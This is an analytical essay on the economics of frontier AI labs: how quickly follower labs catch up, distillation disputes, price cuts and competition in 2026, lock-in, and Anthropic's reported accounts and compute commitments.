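A customer trying a new kind of task is much like someone running a private benchmark, so the longer lags are probably the better guide to how useful these models are.

Gaps in benchmark scores can change quickly. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new flagships in between, but Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time, which may explain some of the difference.

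### What followers still have to pay for

Reading a rival's published method is free, but a follower still has to find out which details matter and then train its own model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that even a lab that immediately knew how to copy a new release might need three months to train its model, during which the leader would keep improving. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so access to other labs' papers hasn't eliminated their research costs. Leading labs also read papers by smaller labs.

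Staff who change employers can take unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. The new employer has to outbid the old one, which is hard for a poorer lab. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. A follower also needs the chips to use what a recruit knows.

Just knowing that something is possible can help a follower catch up. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. A follower in this position avoids the risk of paying for a dead end but still pays for most of the work.

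DeepSeek R1 is the best-known case of a follower catching up. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoning model, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, with open weights, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the training compute behind OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. US technology shares fell sharply, partly because investors wondered whether the leading labs needed so many chips. But Epoch AI's estimate covers only R1's training, and DeepSeek had also paid for earlier experiments.

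A follower can avoid the cost of pretraining by downloading an open-weight model like R1 and paying only to run or adapt it. But it then starts from a model that is already months behind the frontier.

A thief who copied a leading lab's weights would have the same model as the leader, but would still need chips to run it. The weights don't contain the method for training the next model, so a thief who could not improve the stolen one would fall behind as soon as the leader trained a successor.

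A follower can also wait for the cost to fall. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year chips do 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better methods make the same computing 2.8 times as effective. Cheaper chips alone would take nearly seven years to cut the cost of matching a given model to a tenth, while cheaper chips and better methods together would take about 20 months.

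### Distillation

Distillation probably helps followers most. They have to pay for the stronger model's answers, a base model good enough to learn from them, and the training.

The model answers used for distillation are cheap to buy. Epoch AI found that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens through its use of Claude. Willison's price comparison implies that Anthropic charged $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 in October 2026. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million, far less than developing a frontier model costs.

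It is less clear how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the training method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit for its contribution. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the smaller model did much worse on some benchmarks. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI concludes that distillation can let a follower get several times more out of its compute.

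Size limits what a distilled model can learn. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics contest. After distillation from R1, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks and badly elsewhere. Distillation can't fully replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that a model usually needs to reason well across many kinds of task.

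Followers also lack the leaders' customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which competitors cannot get by querying those labs' models.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had already made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

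Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

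The commentator 佘 (2026) sides with the developers in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes to the model's architecture and training. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro was better still, although Anthropic had by then strengthened its defences against distillation. This makes it unlikely that Moonshot's progress depends entirely on copying, but it doesn't show how much copying helped. Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier or answers from another company's model.

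How much distillation helps Chinese labs catch up matters to an American lab deciding how much to spend. If it explains most of the catch-up, better defences could cheaply lengthen the American lab's lead, but blocking accounts won't help much if Chinese labs mostly rely on their own research.

### Can small budgets catch up anyway?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that models trained on small budgets will approach the frontier even if no lab copies another's model. They imagine two labs that each spend $1,000 on a training run. One keeps spending $1,000 on each later model, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods, so the small lab's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the large lab's 14-fold.

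They then apply a scaling law of the Chinchilla type:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The large lab runs into diminishing returns sooner because it increases its compute faster. The table follows the two labs over 15 years.

| Year | Large lab's budget per run | Gap in loss | How far behind the small lab is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
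| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The gap in loss between the two labs peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. By year 15, the large lab spends $200 billion on a run that achieves a loss only 0.03 lower than the other lab's $1,000 run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that money alone may not protect any company's advantage in the long term.

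But the small lab falls further behind in time every year. If AGI requires a certain loss, the large lab gets there years earlier. The argument therefore has little bearing on who wins a race to AGI. It is more relevant to the value of winning, because the runner-up's model may eventually predict text almost as well.

Whether a follower's model is almost as useful as the leader's depends on the work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the original paper, shows that the same two models can converge on one measure while moving apart on another. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, is meek.

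Suppose the leader's model makes an error on 0.5 percent of steps and the follower's on 1 percent. The leader completes a ten-step task 95 percent of the time and the follower 90 percent. The leader can complete tasks of up to 138 steps at least half the time, and the follower tasks of up to 68. Later, the leader's error rate falls to 0.02 percent and the follower's to 0.1 percent. The models are now less than one percentage point apart on ten-step tasks, but the longest tasks they complete at least half the time are about 3,465 steps for the leader and 692 for the follower. A customer with short tasks would hardly notice the difference, but one with very long tasks would have more reason than before to pay for the leader's model.

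The framework of Fogelson and colleagues doesn't cover winner-takes-all rewards, because these rewards depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lab with a tiny advantage can win the whole contract. Labs therefore still have a reason to race for such prizes even if their models converge in capability.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute diminishing returns to models getting ever closer to a fixed body of human text. They cautioned that returns may not diminish in the same way with newer training methods such as reinforcement learning, which can teach a model skills that are not in the text. When they tested their prediction against published benchmark scores, cheap-to-run models were converging with the best ones. A comparison by model size was inconclusive, but if anything that gap was constant or growing.

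### A tenfold gap in compute

The Meek Models calculation assumes that every lab gets the same methods at the same time. Epoch AI asks how a real follower would get those methods, and doubts that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Its example is a wide gap, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Followers are unlikely to close such a gap by inventing better methods, because the leaders have more compute for experiments and probably the best researchers. Copying published ideas doesn't close it either, since the leaders copy them too. Distillation does favour followers, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it reduces the compute they need by less than a factor of ten.

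The earlier formula converts these ratios into months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is 12 months behind. If distillation makes its compute go three times as far, the lag falls to about six months, and if five times as far, to under four.

These figures are close to the measured lags of four to seven months. The match is rough because nobody outside the labs knows their exact compute, but it fits Epoch AI's view that copying helps followers a great deal without closing the gap. Copying may halve a follower's delay without ever putting it in the lead.

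### The November chip rule

Chinese labs could use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

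It is too early to measure the effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as competitive on release as before. Suppose Moonshot's models are always 64 days behind on release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. With six months between releases, Moonshot's best model would be about five months behind on average. With a year between releases, it would be about eight months behind on average and 14 months behind just before each release.

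The open-weight frontier as a whole might slip much less. The rule doesn't restrict Amazon's use of chips for its own models, and Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind in December. Chinese labs that lose access to chips would also have more reason to distil, which saves compute.

### Keeping the best model in the lab

A leader could stop competitors from distilling its best model by not selling access to it. Competitors would also have more trouble finding out what was possible, although staff could still leave and outsiders could still steal the leader's work. The leader could still use the model to speed up its own research.

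*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. This debate is about safety, but holding models back would also affect competitors.

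The main cost of holding back a new model is lost revenue. Suppose the model would earn a lab $1.5 billion a month more than its old one, after serving costs. Holding it back for six months would cost $9 billion. If that lengthened the lab's lead over followers that rely on distillation from six months to 12, it would be far cheaper than gaining the same six months by spending more. That would take about three times the compute, which for a lab with a $100 billion budget would mean more than $200 billion extra a year.

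A lab gains nothing by holding back a new model if another leading lab releases an equally good one. Customers would move to the rival, the lab would lose sales of its older models as well, and followers could distil the rival's model instead. Since GPT-4, another company has usually beaten the leader's score within about three months. A lab could therefore hold back for six months only if its main competitors did the same or if its lead were unusually long.

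The lab would also lose customer feedback. It could limit these losses by selling the model to a few trusted customers, but each would be another possible source of leaks.

Holding models back would also distort the measured gaps. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap because closed labs don't always release their best models. If a leader held its new models back while followers kept releasing theirs, its measured lead would shrink even as its real lead grew.

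## Why competing labs may have to sell below full cost

When a follower catches up with a leading lab, customers who can get the same work from either can choose the cheaper one. According to the counter-argument, this will keep prices too low to cover the cost of the models.

If a lab charges less than its serving cost, each extra sale makes its loss bigger. If it charges more than serving cost but less than full cost, each sale helps pay for research and training, but the lab never recovers all of that money. Separately, the owners can lose money by selling the company or its data centres for less than they put in.

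The counter-argument only requires that the price fall between serving cost and full cost. A lab can avoid selling below serving cost by raising its price or turning customers away, but it can't recover what it spent on training by refusing to sell. The owners don't always lose money when the lab does, since a buyer who believes in AGI might pay a lot for a company that has never covered its full cost.

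Some labs have probably also sold below serving cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their variable costs, and noted some signs that prices were even lower. A lab may accept such losses for a while to win customers, but it can stop at any time.

### Two labs with equal models

Suppose a lab spends $20 billion to train a model and expects to sell 4 billion units of work, each of which costs $2 to serve. Training adds $5 to each unit, so the full cost is $7.

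A second lab has an equally good model and the same costs. At first both charge $7, and each sells 4 billion units. If one cuts its price to $6.90 and wins every customer, it sells 8 billion units at $4.90 above serving cost, which gives it $39.2 billion towards its training bill instead of $20 billion. The other lab would then sell nothing, so it would cut its price to $6.80. Each lab can gain by undercutting the other as long as the price is clearly above the $2 serving cost. At $3, a lab with half the market earns $4 billion after serving costs, but it would earn $7.2 billion by taking the whole market at $2.90.

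| Price per unit | Each lab's income after serving costs | Result after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $20 billion | 0 |
| $5 | $12 billion | −$8 billion |
| $3 | $4 billion | −$16 billion |
| $2 | 0 | −$20 billion |

Both labs act rationally at each step. The $20 billion has already been spent whatever they charge, so each lab compares the price only with the $2 it costs to serve the customer.

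Economists call this Bertrand competition. Companies usually avoid it because their products differ or customers find it hard to switch. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that AI labs have unusually little protection from it. At least three labs have similar models, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see how similar they are. The labs also have similar costs, and each can sell worldwide. Railways and utilities sometimes kept prices high by colluding, but Narayanan and Kapur think collusion would fail in AI because slightly weaker models would still compete for the same customers.

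If both labs expected a price of $2, training a model would look like a bad investment. A lab might train one anyway because it thought its model would be better, or because it wanted to reach AGI first and treated income from this model as a bonus. So as more labs come to believe that the first to reach AGI will take most of the value, more of them will keep training models that don't earn back their cost.

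### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases this estimate on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

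Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by 66 percent a quarter when that level is new, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that labs may be able to charge a brief premium for a new ability before competition and better technology remove it.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices, about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The two estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's figure tracks the cheapest model at a given score, so it describes a customer who switches every time a cheaper model appears. Zhu compares the list prices of all the models on sale, adjusted for capability. Zhu also couldn't establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, though the data on how many tokens each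 model needs per task were thin.

In Zhu's data, labs rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. The price of a given level of capability fell almost entirely because new models did more for about the same price, and it did not fall from January to July 2026.

A lower price may not reduce profit, because serving costs are also falling. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, attributes a five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because those labs' models are also getting cheaper to run.

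But cheaper serving only partly protects a lab from falling prices. If the price in the example falls from $7 to $3.50 and the serving cost from $2 to $1, the lab keeps the same percentage of each sale but has $2.50 a unit left for training instead of $5. It must then sell 8 billion units instead of 4 billion to recover the same $20 billion training cost, and more if the next model costs more to train.

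Customers may well buy that much more. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, which routes requests to many labs' models. By October 2026, the average price of a token on Vercel had fallen to 43 percent of its April level, yet customers' total spending had risen, so they must have bought at least 2.3 times as many tokens.

### The price cuts of 2026

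Labs began to cut prices openly in the summer of 2026. The table uses prices from Woolf's timeline to show what OpenAI and Anthropic charged per million output tokens before and after each main change.

| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | $1.20 |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $30 | $20 |
| September 22 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | $20 | $10 |
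| September 22 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Luna | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| September 22 | Anthropic replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 | $25 | $20 |

Google joined the price cuts in August by launching Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, according to the Chinese television report *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (央视财经, 2026). Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5 the same month.

Some of the largest price cuts don't appear in output prices. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and labs charge a lower rate for text they have already processed. On September 1, Anthropic cut this rate by 75 percent with Fable 5.1. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75 percent cheaper for coding agents, although its other prices stayed the same.

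Labs also undercut their own best models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 at $50 per million output tokens. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 at $10, and Woolf found the two comparable in use. If so, OpenAI had less than four weeks to charge a premium for this level of capability.

Both labs said they were passing on savings from more efficient models (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). This is probably at least partly true, but a lab without competitors could have kept the savings as profit. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent five weeks after announcing the model, and its own comparison of quality and cost suggests that Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model at the old price. If the new price covers the serving cost, the old price was at least five times what it cost OpenAI to serve the model in July. Competition seems to have removed a large margin quickly.

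Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was making it harder for both labs to profit. He thinks optimistic investors wrongly assume that better models will sell for higher prices, which isn't how technology markets have usually worked.

### Losses that come from growth

A lab can also lose money every year even though each of its models pays for itself. Dario Amodei gave an example in a 2025 Cheeky Pint interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. But the lab also spends $1 billion on the next model in 2024, so it loses $800 million that year.

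The table continues his example for two more years, on the assumption that training costs level off in 2026.

| Year | Income from the last model | Cost of training the next | Result for the year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | −$8.9 billion |
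| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |

The lab recovers three years of losses in the first year that it stops increasing its training budget. Its 2025 accounts would resemble those of a lab in a ruinous price war, since both lose billions. An investor can tell them apart by checking whether each model earns back its own training cost. In the price war it doesn't, so the lab would still lose money if it stopped increasing its training budget.

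Amodei's numbers leave out serving costs. If these were half of income, each model would only recover its training cost, and the lab would make no profit in 2026. His tenfold growth in training costs is also faster than the labs' actual growth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows about 3.5-fold a year. If each model earns twice its training cost and the next costs 3.5 times as much, the lab loses 75 cents for every dollar of income, compared with $4 at tenfold growth. It makes a profit if growth falls below twofold.

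A growing lab also has to guess its future income, because building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Amodei (Fortune, 2026). A lab with income of $10 billion that expected tenfold growth a year would forecast $1 trillion in two years, and could in theory commit about that much to data centres. Even if its income grew fivefold a year, it would have only $250 billion and owe about four times that.

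### What happens if a lab stops training

A lab that is losing money on the next model could stop training and keep selling the current one. In Amodei's example, a lab that trained nothing in 2025 would collect $2 billion that year and be $1.1 billion ahead overall.

This works only if the lab can keep its prices up while its rivals improve. Dubach argues in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that open models would catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. Suppose the lab has to cut its price by 66 percent a quarter, Epoch AI's estimate for a newly reached level of capability. If it sells the same amount each quarter, it collects about $750 million over the year and falls roughly $150 million short of its costs. It would earn very little the following year. Lower prices could improve this result by attracting more customers, but the lab would also have to pay to serve them.

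A lab that stops developing new models can therefore recover some money before leaving the business, but it won't remain a frontier lab. Stopping is worth considering if the lab doesn't expect its next model to pay for itself. A lab that hopes to reach AGI first has even less reason to stop, because it would also give up its chance at the prize.

If all the labs slowed down together, none would lose its place among them, but *Unit economics vs. the singularity* points out that slower progress gives cheaper competitors more time to catch up. In the table, Amodei's lab makes $10 billion in 2026 because its model still earns twice its training cost after spending levels off. Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push prices towards serving cost at that same point, so the lab can make this profit only if something other than constant improvement keeps prices up.

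### Scarce computing capacity

The bidding war between the two equal labs assumes that either could serve every customer. If each has only enough chips to serve 4 billion units and already sells them all at $7, neither gains by cutting its price to $6.90. Narayanan and Kapur report that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce compute to keep the labs' margins high for this reason, but they consider the scarcity temporary.

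Supply is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand would have to grow faster than agent capacity to keep chips scarce. It might, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots do.

The price cuts of September 2026 suggest that scarce capacity was no longer holding up the price of many models, because a lab that can't serve all its customers has little reason to offer them a discount. It has more reason to discount a model that needs fewer chips, since it can serve more customers with the same hardware. Anthropic, for example, said that Opus 5.5 needed less compute than Opus 5.

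Even when scarcity keeps prices high, the profit may go to whoever owns the chips. If rents rise until serving a unit costs $5 instead of $2, a lab charging $7 has only $2 left to put towards its training costs. A lab that signed a long contract at the old rent would still have $5 left, but one that has to rent more capacity now wouldn't.

### What customers pay for the best model

Customers do pay more for better models. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) compares prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many labs' models. In October 2026, closed models cost an average of $0.52 per million tokens, 6.2 times the $0.084 average for open models. In January, the ratio was 4.3. Closed models made up 30 percent of the tokens in October but 72 percent of the spending.

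Nicolas concludes that a lab doesn't need to protect any single model for long if it keeps releasing better ones. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new leading model about every eight weeks, roughly half the time open models need to catch up. Nicolas also cites readings of Anthropic's prospectus in which the company's income is well above its serving costs, which would be impossible if competition had already pushed all prices down to the cost of serving.

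Although the ratio rose, the difference in dollars fell, and labs have to pay for training in dollars. In January closed models cost $0.93 more per million tokens than open ones, but by October they cost only $0.44 more. Closed models' share of the tokens sold on OpenRouter also fell, from 68 to 30 percent. Total token sales on OpenRouter would have had to grow almost fivefold in those nine months to keep the extra income from closed models' higher prices the same. However, OpenRouter's users are probably more sensitive to price than most. Nicolas also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86 percent of companies' AI spending, up from 67 percent a year earlier.

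How large a premium a lab needs depends on how long it stays ahead. In the earlier market of 8 billion units a year, one lab might have a better model while its rival sells at $2. If the leader stays ahead all year and wins every customer, it must charge $2.50 more than its rival to recover $20 billion. If it stays ahead for only three months, it sells 2 billion units and must charge $10 more. Releasing another model after three months would restore the premium, but the lab would have to pay for that model too.

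The two leading labs also compete with each other. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and customers were paying a premium for either over cheaper models. But Anthropic charged a quarter as much as OpenAI for text the model had already processed, which according to Woolf makes up most of a coding agent's bill.

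### Lock-in

Customers can easily switch between raw models. Woolf notes that a programmer can often do it by changing one setting. Narayanan and Kapur agree, but expect labs to make switching harder by selling complete products and services instead of access to a model. They call this moving "up the stack".

They base the argument partly on six older industries that needed huge investment. Airlines have typically kept 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Business software companies, by contrast, have kept their high margins for decades, largely because their customers find it hard to leave. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation explains the poor profits of railways, electricity and telecoms better than competition does.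 If he is right, those three industries are weaker evidence about AI, which governments regulate much less tightly.

An AI lab could lock in a company by storing its documents, past conversations and instructions for routine work. It might also sign the company to a multi-year contract. The most extreme case would be an AI "digital worker" that learned how every team operated. Anthropic launched an early product of this kind, Claude Tag, in June 2026. A company replacing its digital worker would have to teach the new one how its teams operated, unless the old product let customers export that knowledge.

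How much lock-in is worth to the lab depends on how far ahead the customer plans. Suppose a company uses 1 million units a year and would have to spend $3 million once to switch labs. If it looks only one year ahead, its current lab can charge up to $3 a unit more than a rival before switching saves money. If it looks three years ahead, the limit falls to $1. In the earlier example, a lab with half the market needed $5 a unit above serving cost, so this much lock-in would help but not be enough.

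Labs will also compete to sign customers before they are locked in. If each new customer will later bring in an extra $3 million, two equal labs may both offer discounts of up to $3 million to win it, and some may sell below serving cost for a time. Lock-in would then mostly delay profits without increasing them much. It would benefit a lab whose customers signed up before anyone had to bid for them.

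Labs have had mixed results so far in locking in customers. They have tried to build marketplaces around their models, but OpenAI's GPT store failed, and Anthropic's plugins are too simple to keep customers from leaving. Large companies often insist on being able to move their data, and much of it is stored in other firms' software. Microsoft and Google already sell office software to these companies and can include AI in the price, so they may benefit from lock-in more than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

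Narayanan and Kapur show why labs can't rely on high sales at low margins. They assume that the industry has to recover $4 to $8 trillion of investment over five years. At a 5 percent profit margin, that would take $16 to $32 trillion in revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

### When high fixed costs leave only one or two sellers

Korinek and Vipra argue that the same high costs could end the price war by driving most of the labs out. A market can support only as many labs as can cover their fixed costs of research and training. At $7 a unit, sales in the example leave $40 billion a year after serving costs, enough for two labs that each spend $20 billion on training. If training rises to $40 billion per lab, the market would have to double to support both. If it stays the same size, only one lab can survive.

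The number of labs the market can support therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market, and Korinek and Vipra said in 2024 that this was unclear. Even a small difference in growth rates adds up over several years. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year and income after serving costs grew threefold, a market that could support five labs at first could support only two after six years.

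A single supplier would also have a lower cost per unit. If two labs split sales of 8 billion units evenly, each has a full cost of $7 per unit, because both pay for training. One lab that sold all 8 billion would have a full cost of $4.50 per unit. Economists call a market like this a natural monopoly. The surviving lab could lower its price to $6 and still make a profit of $12 billion a year.

The survivor's high profits might not attract a new competitor. A newcomer would have to spend $20 billion first, and it would know that another price war could then push the price down to $2.

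Korinek and Vipra compare AI labs with the early internet platforms, many of which lost money for years until a few became dominant. They think AI could go the same way because users tend to stay with what they know, users' data can improve the model, and a lab could use its best model to speed up its research. However, a person gains little from other people using the same chatbot, so this force is weaker than it was for platforms. Some smaller companies had already given up by 2024. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

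But the number of strong labs was also growing. In September 2023 OpenAI had a large lead with GPT-4. A year later, 14 companies had better models than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Narayanan and Kapur think the frontier will stay competitive. The price cuts of 2026 fit that view, but they also fit the early stage of a shake-out, when several firms are still spending heavily to outlast one another.

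A lab that sells below full cost can still profit if its rival quits first. If two equal labs sell at $2 for three years while each spends $20 billion a year on training, each loses $60 billion. If one then quits, the other could charge $7, make $20 billion a year, and recover its losses in another three years. Both labs can see this, so each has a reason to wait for the other to leave, much as in Shubik's dollar auction. Google could wait much longer than a lab with no other business.

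The survivor could charge $7 only if customers had no good, cheap alternative. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising. DeepSeek and Moonshot now publish the weights of strong models too. Even if every other frontier lab closed, the last one could charge only for what its model did better than these open models.

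## What the labs earn, what they owe and what they could recover

Until October 2026, outsiders had to guess whether any frontier lab was covering all its costs. Anthropic then published its accounts in its prospectus, and on November 2 it added its third-quarter results. Its sales in 2026 have roughly covered its spending, including research and training. But it has committed to buying far more compute than its current sales could pay for.

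### Anthropic's accounts

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue and operating results from both filings. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, which for a lab include training the next model.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
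|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures. The compute figures come from two reports of the filings: EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) for the first half and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) for the third quarter.

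Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. It rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its long-term contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

These results are better than the counter-argument would predict. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's compute spending has grown from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A lab whose sales cover today's much larger research budget must have earned back its earlier, smaller budgets several times over. Similarly, by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised from investors.

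But the third quarter ended on September 30, only eight days after that month's largest price cuts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contract discounts had already reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. The fourth quarter will be a better test of whether Anthropic can cover its full cost during a price war.

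### A loss of $104 billion that used almost no cash

Anthropic also reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but its operating losses over those nine months came to only $1.3 billion.

Nearly all the rest comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender puts in $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, those shares are worth $3 billion, and the company has to record a $2 billion loss, though it pays out no cash. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because the lender can get $3 billion of shares for a $1 billion loan. The loss appears because investors think the company is worth more. If the share price had fallen, the same accounting rule would have produced a profit.

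Mowshowitz says the holders have in effect already converted these notes. He puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half at plus $3.9 billion.

Press figures for compute costs conflict too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts first-half spending on computing for research at $9.7 billion, on top of $2.4 billion for serving customers. These add up to $12.1 billion, but Anthropic reported $8.9 billion for all compute and infrastructure in its filing. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries. Kahn also reports that Anthropic earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing. Based on the filing's figures, it earned $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter but $1.72 in the third.

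### Why the totals for its commitments differ

In autumn 2026, reports of what Anthropic had promised to spend ranged from $475 billion to just over $900 billion. The totals covered different contracts and were taken at different dates.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing contracts in the October prospectus |
| Up to $750 billion | The same, plus deals to lease chips |
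| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the November 10 amendment |

Other totals lie in between, such as the one in the title of Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, used a draft of the prospectus and also reached $750 billion, but up to $150 billion of that was for deals still under negotiation.

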